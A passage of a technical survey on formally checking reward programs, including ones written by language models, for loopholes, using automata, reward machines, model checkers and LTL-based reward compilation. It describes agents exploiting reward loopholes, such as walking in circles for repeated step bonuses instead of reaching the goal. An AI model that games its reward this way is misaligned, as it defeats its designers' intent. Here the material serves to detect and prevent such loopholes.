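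A single query also covers only one step or a fixed number of steps. To cover runs of any length, someone has to find a statement that stays true from each step to the next, such as "each payment lowers `best` by at least 0.01" here. Rounding can also cause errors, because Python evaluates `0.3 - 0.2 >= 0.1` as false, while a solver that uses exact real numbers evaluates it as true. Solvers can reproduce Python's rounding, but this is usually slower.

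### The closest working pipeline

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest working system. It checks Python programs written by a language model, but the programs are robot plans, not rewards. The robot's designer supplies safety rules in temporal logic and two kinds of functions. Some read a sensor and return true or false, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, and others make the robot act, such as `stop()`. Each function corresponds to a proposition. Given a task and the functions, GPT-4o-mini writes a plan that uses them.

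A standard parser turns the plan into a syntax tree, which places the condition and branches of an `if`, for example, below it. The translator works down the tree from the top, replaces each keyword with a small ready-made automaton, and joins the pieces. An `if` becomes a fork and a `while` becomes a loop. The translator cannot handle code structures that its built-in translation rules don't cover. The model checker NuSMV then checks the automaton, combined with a model of the world, against the rules the plan must follow.

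That model has 2ⁿ states for n sensor propositions, one for each combination of true and false, and an arrow from every state to every state. In the model, a pedestrian can therefore appear or vanish at any moment. This over-approximation requires no knowledge of the world, and a plan that passes the check obeys the rules whatever the sensor readings are.

In one demonstration, a wheeled outdoor robot had to turn right at an intersection under the rule G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), which forbids a command to move in the step after the robot sees a pedestrian. The same prompt with different random seeds produced two plans. The first stopped for a pedestrian but drove on without looking again, and the checker returned a counterexample in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. The second plan passed. In another demonstration, an indoor robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed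 to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. The checker found that one plan would fail if somebody took the backpack and answered "no", because the robot would ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there. Yang and colleagues argue that experiments would probably miss such a case.

They also prove that if plans each obey a safety rule, running them one after another obeys it too, as long as the transitions between them do. This makes long tasks easier to verify. Adding reward terms together carries no such guarantee against loopholes, because a new term can change which policy is best.

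The checker's verdicts can also serve as training data. Yang and colleagues collected 100 plans that passed and fine-tuned the language model on them. On new driving tasks, the probability of satisfying each rule rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Putting one example in the prompt worked equally well without fine-tuning. On a robot dog with different functions and rules, the average improvement was 30 percent.

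Much of this would carry over to reward code, since an `if` means the same in both kinds of program, and a returned number could take the place of an action. But the automata printed in the paper omit variable assignments as irrelevant to the rules, and in reward code those assignments hold the program's memory. If a translator dropped `memory["key_paid"] = True` from the worked example, the automaton could give the key bonus on every step, and a checker would raise a false alarm. The world model would also need replacing, because if every combination of facts can follow every other, the agent can reach the goal in one step through a closed door, and no useful comparison of returns is possible.

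### Is there a version for reward code?

As of December 2026, no published system appears to take reward code written by a language model, translate it into an automaton and check it against an intended property. Later work comes close in several ways. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) converts plans to automata in the same way, then uses the model checker's results to train a classifier that predicts whether plans comply with rules stated in plain language. The classifier is over 90% accurate in four domains, including driving and indoor navigation, but it gives an estimated probability, not a proof. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies model checking to policies.

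*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a system for ordinary software in which a language model writes C code, a NuSMV model and a piece that connects the two from one description. The connecting piece is meant to make the NuSMV model more likely to match the code. This avoids writing a translator, but the proof then applies to a NuSMV model that may not match the code. In other work the survey covers, researchers corrected the generated models by hand before checking them.

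The closest work on code that decides rewards concerns graders for programming tasks. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) have one agent translate a task's description into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and another translate its tests. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the best model detected 72.8% of the conflicts, and the highest rate of formal proof was 51.1%. Because a proof applies to the original task only if the translation is faithful, they also examined 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful. SpecGuard uses neither automata nor temporal logic. It finds tests that no correct program can pass, whereas loopholes usually come from tests that an incorrect program can pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for that second kind of flaw by fuzzing graders, or trying many generated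 inputs, before training begins, which can reveal gaps but can't prove that there are none.

### Having the language model write the machine

Translation is unnecessary if the language model writes an automaton directly. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used a cautious version of this approach in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the LARL-RM algorithm. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and explain how to turn right at a light. They then prompted it to map the explanation to propositions such as "the light is green", and then to the states and transitions of a finite automaton.

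This automaton only marks which sequences of events might earn a reward. The algorithm learns the reward machine from experience. The agent records the events and rewards of each episode, and when the current reward machine predicts the wrong rewards for an episode, the algorithm adds that episode to a collection. It then looks for the smallest machine that fits both the whole collection and the language model's advice, using a propositional logic solver to check whether a machine with one state fits, then two, and so on. If an episode earns a reward that the advice had ruled out, the algorithm adds the episode to the prompt and has the language model write a new automaton, up to a fixed number of times.

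In two simulated driving tasks, the advice made learning about 30% faster. In the second, one of the language model's automata required the car to pass a particular intersection, although any route could earn the true reward, and the correction loop removed the requirement. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that the algorithm almost surely learns a machine equivalent to the true one, even if the language model always gives the worst possible answer. The proof requires episodes of a minimum length, which depends on the sizes of the world and the automata. For a world with 25 states, a true machine with five and an advice automaton with two, the minimum is 900 steps.

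The guarantee applies only when the agent can already sample the true reward, so LARL-RM does not help anyone decide what to reward. It could, however, convert reward code that nobody can read into an automaton, because it needs only the code's outputs. The learned automaton would reproduce any loophole in the code, so a checker could look for it there. But the two are proven equivalent only in the limit of unlimited experience. After finite training, the automaton may still be wrong about sequences the agent has not tried, which is where an undiscovered loophole would be.

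ARM-FM relies more heavily on the language model, because the machines GPT-4o writes supply rewards directly. GPT-4o is prompted to use as few states as possible, to define events as facts about the world rather than raw actions, and to include intermediate rewards that guide the agent. A critic model then works through a list of questions to look for missing cases, unreachable states and unintended loops. It also has to ensure that the reward sizes "do not allow for reward hacking". The critic either approves the draft or lists changes for the first model to make. The models write and review the labelling functions using similar prompts.

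The machine for the key-and-door world needed three rounds and no human correction. It gives rewards of 0.2 for getting the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent loses the key, the machine subtracts 0.2 and returns to its initial state, whereas the worked example stores a flag to prevent a second key bonus.

People had to step in on other tasks. In one grid world, the draft did not account for the agent dropping the key. In another, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding progress such as entering new rooms. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the loop of generator and critic did not prevent the first reward values from leading the arm to grasp an object and never move it to its destination, so a person rescaled them.

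The method teaches agents well. In three difficult grid worlds, the agent with the generated reward machine learned the task, while the alternatives, including an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself, made no progress. In a world similar to Minecraft, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had several open models write machines for 1,000 tasks and found that larger models were correct more often. But another language model judged correctness, so this result shows that the machines were plausible more than it proves they were correct.

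The printed diamond machine shows why a language model's review is a weak substitute for a mechanical one. Its list of states ends at u₃, yet one transition leads to u₄. Its transitions run from u₀ to u₁ for wood, from u₁ to u₂ for stone and so on, but all four of its rewards are for moves from u₀ to u₁. As printed, it rewards only wood. The trained agent did complete the sequence, so the machine that ran probably differed from the printed one. A few lines of code would have caught the inconsistencies in the printed machine. Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave formal verification of their machines to future work.

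### What a finite automaton leaves out

A reward machine can express sequences, choices and repetition, but its memory is a fixed set of states. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) give the example of an agent that moves some distance north and must then move the same distance south, which would require a separate state for every possible distance. They use a language whose specifications can store the distance in a variable, but the resulting machine may have infinitely many states. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) similarly adds registers that hold numerical values.

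This extra power makes checking harder. A machine with two unlimited counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general which of its states it will ever reach. In training, though, episodes usually have a maximum length, which also limits any counter that rises by at most one per step, so a finite machine can do the same job. With 500 steps, that machine needs 501 states to track one counter and up to 251,001 to track two. A language model could hardly write out the larger machine state by state, and a person could not read it. It would be more practical to write a short program with two counters and translate that into the finite machine.

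Converting a reward that changes smoothly into an automaton also loses a different kind of information. ARM-FM's machine for the robot arm gives a reward when the gripper comes near the object, when it grasps it and when the object nears its destination. Until the first of these events, a gripper 30 cm away receives the same reward as one that has almost arrived, whereas the progress bonus rewards each centimetre of progress. The distance calculation moves into the labelling function, which determines what counts as "near", and a check of the automaton assumes that those labels are correct.

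## Checks on the automaton and the faults they catch

Once a reward program is in automaton form, an engineer can run four kinds of checks on it. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Check | What it needs | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| bounds and signs of single rewards | the automaton | a penalty that shrinks as behaviour gets worse |
| unreachable and dead states | the automaton | a flag that the code never sets |
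| cycles with a positive total reward | the automaton, plus an environment model to discard impossible cycles | a bonus that the agent can collect again and again |
| best return with and without the intended property | the automaton, the environment model and the discount factor | a best policy that violates the property |

Only the comparison of best returns determines whether a program has a loophole. The checks that take less computation show where to look more closely, and sometimes they are enough to rule out a loophole.

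### Bounds and signs on single steps

The key-and-door function translated above returns only eight different numbers, from 0 to 0.52, so the designer can read its bounds from its table and compare them with the environment's own reward. The Farama Foundation lists the reward in MiniGrid, the collection that includes this grid world, as 1 − 0.9 × (step_count / max_steps) for success and 0 for failure. The reward for success therefore ranges from almost 1 for a quick success to 0.1 for one on the last permitted step.

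Suppose the designer requires that reaching the goal always earns more than opening the door, which earns 0.3. If an episode lasts at most 640 steps, the reward breaks this requirement from step 498 on. The violation does no harm, because the door bonus comes only once and the agent doesn't have to give up the goal to get it.

Bounds can also show that a reward program doesn't make avoiding the goal the best strategy. If each step that doesn't reach the goal earns at most c, a policy that never reaches it has a return of at most c/(1 − γ), or 100c with γ = 0.99. Suppose one recorded run reaches the goal on step 20 and has a return of 0.80. If c is below 0.008, no policy that avoids the goal can match that run. This proof requires one successful run and the bound c, but no model of the environment.

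### A racing reward in UPPAAL

The fullest published example of such checks is a reward for a simulated racing car. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues built the reward by hand in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks and variables. Each goal, such as staying in the middle of the road, holding 100 km/h or avoiding damage, has its own automaton, and each state has its own reward formula. The car receives the sum of the rewards from all the automata. The model has 6 automata with 21 states in total. After the checks, a translator turns the model into a Java program that gives the car its rewards during training, so the car trains on the same reward that the team checked.

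The environment model lets each signal, such as speed or position on the road, take any value on a grid between two limits. This is enough for claims about single steps, because those must hold for every combination of values, but not for claims about whole trips, because the model does not include how steering or braking changes the signals.

The team gave good states positive rewards and deviations negative ones, and checked that the formulas kept to this. It prints two of the properties. According to the text, one says that the speed reward is negative whenever the car deviates from its target speed by more than 10 km/h on a straight road:

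AG(Speed.goingStraight ∧ goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10 ⇒ speedX_reward < 0)

AG means "on every path, in every state". The formula covers only cars that are too slow. At 130 km/h the difference is −30, so the condition is false and the formula requires nothing.

The other property is meant to require a positive combined reward when the car is in the centre of the road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. As printed, its condition includes both speederror < 10 and goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10. If both terms denote the same deviation, the condition can never be true, so the property holds whatever the reward is. If speederror is the speed minus the target, the property requires a positive reward when the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. Neither reading matches the paper's description of the property, so the formula may contain a misprint.

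Mallozzi and colleagues report that the checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward, but they don't say which mistakes or how many. They then trained cars with this reward and with a published benchmark reward, which increases with speed along the track and decreases with sideways speed and distance from the centre. Each run lasted until the car had learned to drive and completed 20 laps. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

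| | Benchmark, alone | UPPAAL, alone | Benchmark, with opponents | UPPAAL, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Time in the centre | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

On an empty track, the UPPAAL reward did better on every measure. With opponents, the car trained on it learned in fewer episodes and spent more time in the centre, but got stuck more often. The experiment compares two reward designs, so it doesn't measure what the checking contributed. A fair test would train one car on the UPPAAL reward from before the checks and another on the corrected version.

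Neither printed property covers other cars, and the signals the team lists as part of the model don't include the sensors that detect other cars. The properties also don't establish whether a car standing still in the middle of the road earns a positive combined reward. If it does, the car could collect reward indefinitely by staying parked. One more query could have settled this by requiring the combined reward to be negative at speed zero.

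### Unreachable and dead states

A graph search from the initial state finds every state the automaton can enter. Any other state corresponds to memory contents that never occur, which often means the programmer forgot something. For example, the function by Claude Haiku sets `goal_reached` to false and never changes it. Its automaton has states in which the flag is true, but no transition leads to them, so the search reports them as unreachable.

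Merging states finds the opposite fault, memory that changes but never affects the reward. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of events produces the same rewards from both, and a standard algorithm merges all such pairs. Haiku's later function recorded how far right the agent had walked but never used that information. Its automaton has separate states for each distance, and they all merge. The search can also run backwards from the transitions that give a reward. A state that cannot reach any of these transitions is dead. Dead states are normal after the task is complete, but it is suspicious if dropping a key leads to one.

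### Cycles that pay

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly shows up as a cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero. Standard shortest-path algorithms find such cycles in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. In the key-and-door automaton, they find the loop on u₃, which earns 0.02 for each step forward.

A short certificate can prove that no such cycle exists. It assigns a number h(u) to each state u so that no transition from u to u′ gives a reward greater than h(u) − h(u′). These differences cancel around a cycle, so the cycle's total reward can't exceed zero. If we remove the 0.02 from the key-and-door function, the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for u₀ to u₃ form a certificate. Each value is the sum of the bonuses still to be collected from that state, and together they also prove that the total reward in an episode never exceeds 0.5. With the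 0.02 in place, no certificate exists, because the loop on u₃ would require 0.02 ≤ 0.

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) rule out cycles with positive total reward before the reward values are known. An engineer writes the reward program with the values left blank and adds constraints on them. For the key-and-door world, one constraint is that the reward for reaching the goal must be at least as large as the reward for any other event. Another is that the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it unused must sum to zero or less, since otherwise the agent could keep gaining reward by picking up and dropping the key forever. The machine that GPT-4o wrote for the same kind of world just meets this constraint, with 0.2 for getting the key and −0.2 for losing it.

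An algorithm then looks for reward amounts that make an expert's recorded runs look like the best behaviour. It penalises amounts that break a constraint but does not forbid them, so the final program still needs to be checked. This check is easy because each constraint is a linear inequality. A single recorded run was enough to learn the key-and-door task.

Meeting the constraints did not guarantee a useful reward. Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random amounts that met the constraints. These rewards worked better than the environment's default reward in a large key-and-door world, but in a world of rooms along a corridor, agents needed more training than with the default. In a maze with hidden keys, performance tended to fall as training went on. When Zhou and Li kept only the constraints on signs, such as "dropping an unused key never earns anything", training on the corridor task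 became less stable.

A cycle that earns reward isn't always a fault. A racing car rewarded for speed earns reward on every lap, and it is supposed to go round the track. The boat in CoastRunners also earned reward by going in circles, but in the wrong place. The cycle search finds both, so to tell them apart the designer must also specify the intended behavior as a property to check.

### When walking in circles beats the goal

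One function in the experiments by Wang and colleagues gave 0.02 for every step forward, and its agent walked in circles instead of reaching the goal. A calculation can show whether circling was the best policy or just a habit the learner got stuck in. The function itself is not printed, so the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The program adds 0.02 for each step forward to MiniGrid's own reward, and nothing else.
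- The discount factor is 0.99, the value Wang's team used in training.
- An episode lasts at most 640 steps.
- The quickest way to the goal takes 20 steps.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 0.02 at every step has a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.0. A loop that gives it at every second step returns about 1.0. Reaching the goal on step 20 gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 20/640, or about 0.97, which is about 0.80 after discounting. Step rewards collected on the way add at most 0.36, so the total return from finishing is between 0.80 and 1.17. This is less than the first loop's 2.0, but the range includes 1.0, so it is unclear whether finishing returns more than the second loop.

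Comparing the agent's choices just before the goal is more precise, because the agent can collect the rewards on the way and still decide not to finish. Suppose it has taken 19 steps and is facing the goal. It can step onto the goal for a reward of 0.97 plus 0.02, or it can turn away and push against a wall, walk around the edge of a three-by-three block of cells, or walk around the smallest possible circle, which has four cells. The three-by-three walk earns a reward on two steps out of three, and the smallest circle on every second step. The table gives the value of each choice from that moment.

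| γ | Step onto the goal | Push against a wall | Circle three by three cells | Circle four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The code is the same in all three rows. With γ = 0.98, stepping onto the goal is the best choice, although pushing against a wall is worth almost as much. With γ = 0.999, every kind of circling is worth more than four times as much as the goal.

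With γ = 0.99, the result of the check can depend on whether the program rewards bumping into a wall. If the program only tests whether the agent chose the action "forward", a bump earns the reward, and pushing against a wall is worth twice as much as the goal. If it tests whether the agent's position changed, a bump earns nothing, and the result depends on the available space. In any room with a free three-by-three block of cells, the agent can move in a circle worth more than the goal. In a room with space only for the smallest circle, circling is ahead by only about 0.001, and a route to the goal one step shorter would put the goal ahead. Someone who calculated only the smallest circle by hand would call it a tie, whereas a search of the model compares every possible circle.

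Wang's team describes this kind of fault as rewarding every forward action, which suggests that bumps did earn reward. Either way, the agent's circling was probably the best policy under that function, not a failure of training. Some environments have a built-in penalty for bumps. By default, MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the game NetHack, subtracts 0.01 when a move doesn't advance the game's clock, such as when the agent walks into a wall.

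A policy that can see the step count can also circle for most of the episode and step onto the goal at the end, when reaching the goal still earns 0.1 and one more step forward earns only 0.02. This policy satisfies "the agent eventually reaches the goal" but wastes over 600 steps. The intended property therefore needs a deadline, such as "the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps".

A one-time flag removes the rewarded cycle. If the program rewards a step forward only when `forward_paid` is not yet in memory, and then stores it, the rewarded transition always goes from a state without the flag to one with it. Nothing deletes the flag, so no path leads back, and the transition is not part of any cycle. The term now adds 0.02 at most once, and the agent has no further reason to delay.

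Flags don't prevent detours, though. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is one step from the goal gains slightly by walking nine steps away to collect a one-time bonus of 0.2 and then walking back. This doesn't matter if the bonus is for a key the agent needs anyway, but if it is for entering a side room, the best policy makes an unnecessary trip.

### Potential-based shaping

Cycles that earn reward were a known problem long before language models wrote reward code. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress, and it learned to ride in loops that earned the reward indefinitely. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a general solution, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) introduced earlier, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

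The potential function Φ works like height on a map, so a round trip gains nothing. With discounting, the shaping rewards over an n-step cycle from s back to s sum to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is at most zero if Φ(s) ≥ 0.

If Φ is negative, the cycle search raises a false alarm. Suppose Φ is −0.02 times the distance to the goal and the agent stands still ten cells away. Each step then earns (1 − 0.99) × 0.2 = 0.002, so the search flags standing still as a cycle with positive reward. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 0.2. But walking to the goal also earns exactly 0.2 in shaping, so standing still has no advantage.

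A checker can test whether a reward term is potential-based by writing one linear equation for each transition, reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and checking whether some Φ satisfies all of them. The reward for stepping forward fails this test. An agent that turns left four times returns to its starting state with no reward, so (γ⁴ − 1)Φ(s) = 0, and Φ(s) must be 0. This holds for every state, so every transition would have to give a reward of 0, but a step forward gives 0.02.

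The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. After T steps the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s_T is the last state. If Φ(s_T) isn't zero, policies that end in different states or at different times receive different totals. The code therefore has to treat Φ as zero whenever an episode ends, including at a timeout, and a check on single steps can cover this condition too.

One-time bonuses are close to potential-based shaping. Wang and colleagues point out that a bonus of 0.2 for the key is nearly the change in a potential that is 0 before the agent has had the key and 0.2 afterward. With γ = 0.99, exact shaping adds 0.198 when the agent gets the key, subtracts 0.002 on every later step, and subtracts 0.2 at the end of the episode. These terms sum to zero after discounting, so exact shaping never makes a detour worthwhile, but the simple bonus can.

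Many learners store an estimate of future reward for every state and action. Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values of these estimates. If one learner starts with the potential Φ(s) added to each estimate and another gets the shaping instead, both make the same updates from the same experience. Under most common rules for choosing actions, they also behave identically. A badly chosen potential, like bad initial estimates, can therefore slow learning a great deal, but it can't change which policy is best.

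### Comparing the best returns

The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm take a Markov decision process and compute the highest probability or expected reward that any policy can achieve. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, covers the methods, including those for LTL formulas and for several objectives at once.

1. Write the environment as a Markov decision process and combine it with the reward automaton, so that both advance together.
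2. Add a small automaton that monitors the intended property. For the deadline, it counts steps and enters a state called "late" if the agent has not reached the goal by step 100.
3. Represent the discount by giving every step a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run. A reward t steps from the start then counts with probability γᵗ, so the expected total equals the discounted return.
4. Compute the best expected total over all policies, and then over only those policies that are never late.

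In PRISM's notation, the two queries would look roughly like this:

```
R{"pay"}max=? [ C ]
multi(R{"pay"}max=? [ C ], P>=1 [ G !"late" ])
```

Here C stands for the total reward over a run. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* notes that such queries count only rewards on transitions, which is where a reward machine has them, and that the totals must meet certain finiteness conditions. The totals stay finite because the run has a chance of ending at every step. In Storm, such a query returns "False" if no policy can meet the constraint, which reveals an impossible deadline.

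If the second answer is lower than the first, every best policy violates the property. For the program that gives a reward of 0.02 for every forward action, including bumps into walls, the first answer would be about 2.0 and the second at most 1.59, so the loophole is real. Even the policy that scores 1.59 isn't what the designer intended, because it pushes against walls for most of the 100 steps and reaches the goal just in time.

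If the answers are equal, some best policy meets the deadline, but another may not. To find out, the checker can delete every action that isn't optimal in its state and search the remaining graph for a path to "late". Any such path belongs to a best policy that violates the property.

The discount representation in step 3 works for properties that forbid something, but not for "the agent eventually reaches the goal". With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 20 steps only 82% of the time, so no policy reaches the goal with certainty. Adding a deadline to the property avoids this, because a run that ends before the deadline doesn't violate it.

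Without the discount, the first query can also find cycles that yield reward. In *Rewards & Properties Expressions* (Sarwar, 2024), a PRISM user asks why the maximum number of lane changes in a driving model is always infinity. PRISM's developer Dave Parker replies that the query is fine. An infinite maximum means that some policy can keep collecting reward forever.

Model checkers are more often used on trained policies than on rewards. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, trained a simulated cleaning robot and used Storm to calculate that its policy ran out of energy with probability 0.603. This is easier than checking a reward, because a fixed policy leaves no choices open and the tool only has to build the states that the policy reaches. But the result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. The robot's reward includes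 10 points for idling when the floor is slippery and the room isn't blocked. The robot may be able to collect these points repeatedly, depending on how quickly the floor dries and the battery drains.

### What the checks cost

In the key-and-door world, most of the states come from the environment. An 8×8 grid has 36 cells inside its outer walls, and if a wall with one door divides the space, the agent can stand on 31 of them. With four directions, two possibilities for the key and three for the door (locked, closed or open), one layout has at most 744 states. The reward automaton adds almost none, because its flags duplicate the states of the key and the door. But MiniGrid's reward depends on the step count, and including 640 steps raises the total to 476,160. If each episode also has a new random layout, 300 layouts raise the total to over 140 million.

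Leaving out the clock and treating the goal reward as a constant 0.97 brings one layout back to 744 states. The check then needs much less computation, but it can no longer find the policy that circles until the last moment and then finishes. This abstraction also can't be used if the intended property has a deadline.

Continuous signals make the explosion worse. The racing car's 36 opponent sensors have 10³⁶ combinations even with only ten values each. Mallozzi's team kept its model small by including only the signals that the reward uses, in discrete steps. But a check on a grid doesn't cover the values between the grid points. The backwards speed penalty that GPT-4 wrote for the robot hand is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to nearly 1 and then falls. At grid speeds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the penalty is 0, 0 and 0.22, so it appears to rise with speed and the program passes.

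Building the environment model often takes the most work. For a grid world, a short program can build it by trying every action in every state. For the simulated robot hand, someone would first have to divide positions, speeds and contact forces into a manageable number of cases and estimate the transitions between them. Checks on bounds, signs and unreachable states don't need an environment model.

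## Deriving the reward from a temporal formula instead

All of these checks start from a reward program that somebody has already written. A designer can also work in the opposite direction, by writing the intended property first and letting an algorithm compile it into a reward. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual recipe. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and attaches rewards to transitions so that high reward roughly matches acceptance. A standard learning algorithm does the rest. Nobody chooses the reward for each event by hand, so nobody can forget a flag or write a penalty backwards. (The formula itself can still fail to express what the designer wants.)

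The compiled reward also has to lead the learner to the right policy. A run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the natural score for a policy is the probability that its runs satisfy the formula. But the learner maximises expected return, so the compilation works only if every policy that maximises expected return also maximises that probability.

### A shortcut with a small risk

Suppose the formula is F g, "the agent eventually reaches the goal". The obvious reward is 1 when the agent first reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. On every run, the total reward is then 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

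Suppose the agent has two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal on step 20. The shortcut reaches it on step 5, but one time in ten the agent falls into a pit and never gets out. The safe route satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the shortcut with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.99, though, the safe route has an expected return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, and the shortcut has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.86, so the best policy under the reward takes the shortcut.

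The safe route has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.993. If one agent in a thousand falls into the pit, γ has to be above 0.99993. For any γ below 1, the shortcut has the higher return if the risk is small enough.

If episodes have a maximum length, the designer can cancel the discount by giving a reward of γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ for reaching the goal on step n. The expected return then equals the probability of success. These rewards can become large. With γ = 0.99, the reward for success on step 500 is about 151. Without a time limit, the rewards would have to grow without bound. The theorems below cover this case.

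### What discounted rewards cannot do

A translation here is a computable function that turns a specification φ into a new specification φ′, given the states S, the actions A, the starting state s₀ and the labelling function L. Alur's team calls it *optimality-preserving* if, for all transition probabilities P, every policy that is optimal for φ′ is also optimal for φ. The function does not receive P, because in reinforcement learning these probabilities are usually unknown.

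Their first theorem shows that no such translation exists from "eventually b" to reward machines with discounted reward. The counterexample has four states. One action leads directly to a state where b holds, and the other leads to a waiting state. In the first version, the direct action always works and an agent in the waiting state stays there forever, so a suitable reward must give the direct action a higher return by some margin. The second version changes the probabilities slightly, so that the direct action occasionally fails and the agent leaves the waiting state for b with a tiny probability at each step. Waiting now reaches b with certainty, so the formula ranks it higher. But if the expected wait is long enough, discounting removes almost all the reward that comes after it, and the direct action still has the higher return.

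The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine being finite, so it covers every bounded reward that depends on history. A similar argument covers "always b".

### Average reward

Discounting causes this problem, and the limit-average objective doesn't use it. This objective scores a policy by its expected long-run reward per step. For "eventually b", a reward machine can give a reward of 0 until b occurs and 1 on every step afterwards. A run's average is then 1 if b ever occurs, however long that takes, and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. In the example with the pit, the safe route scores 1 and the shortcut 0.9. Swapping the zeros and ones gives a machine for "b never occurs". Alur and colleagues conclude that average reward works for both reachability and safety.

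Deriving the reward from a temporal formula fails for GF b ("b happens infinitely often") if the reward machine reads only propositions and must work in every environment. The proof starts with an arbitrary machine of this kind, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Compare the loops in the machine where b is true at every step with those where b is never true. Every loop with constant b must have a higher average reward than every loop without b. Otherwise, in a world where the agent chooses between two such loops, a best policy could be one that never sees b. The machine has finitely many loops, so there is a smallest gap between these averages.
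2. Construct a sequence in which b is rare. The machine goes round a loop without b many times, b then occurs once, and the machine returns to the loop. This repeats forever, so b happens infinitely often. But the more often the machine goes round the loop between occurrences, the closer the average reward comes to that of never seeing b.
3. Let the agent choose between this sequence and a gamble. The gamble leads to constant b with probability p and otherwise to a dead end without b.
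4. The rare sequence satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the gamble only with probability p. But if b is rare enough and p is close enough to 1, the gamble has the higher average reward.

The simplest machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b is true. If b occurs on every hundredth step, the average reward is 0.01 per step, while a gamble with p = 0.9 averages 0.9.

### A translation that works

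This left open whether an algorithm could build a suitable reward machine for one particular environment from its states, actions and labels. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that one can, without knowing the transition probabilities. Their translation preserves optimal policies under average reward for all ω-regular properties. These are the properties that Büchi automata can express, and they include every property expressible in LTL.

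The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm combines the environment with an automaton for the formula and looks for accepting end components, which are sets of states where the agent can satisfy the formula by staying forever and visiting every state infinitely often. With probability 1, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it eventually settles in such a set. The algorithm picks some of these sets and fixes one action for each state in them. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 on every step while the agent follows the fixed actions inside a set, and 0 forever once the agent deviates.

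The actions must be fixed because a set may contain a state where the agent can stand still and never see b. If the machine rewarded any behaviour inside the set, standing still there would earn the full reward. With fixed actions, a policy's expected average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and some policy with the highest possible probability has an expected average reward equal to that probability.

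In the sequence where b occurs on every hundredth step, this machine gives a reward of 1 on all hundred steps. It can identify the whole loop because it reads states and actions. The impossibility proof covers only machines that read propositions, so the two results are consistent.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine stores every transition that has occurred and works out the sets from those. It may reward the wrong behaviour at first, but a finite beginning doesn't affect the long-run average. The drawback is that the machine can be very large, since with only 100 conceivable transitions it might have to store any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) collections of them. If the possible transitions are known, the machine is about as large as the automaton for the formula.

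Le and colleagues also show that a reward without memory cannot do this, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car repeats the same step forever, just like a car that never visits, so both get the same long-run average reward.

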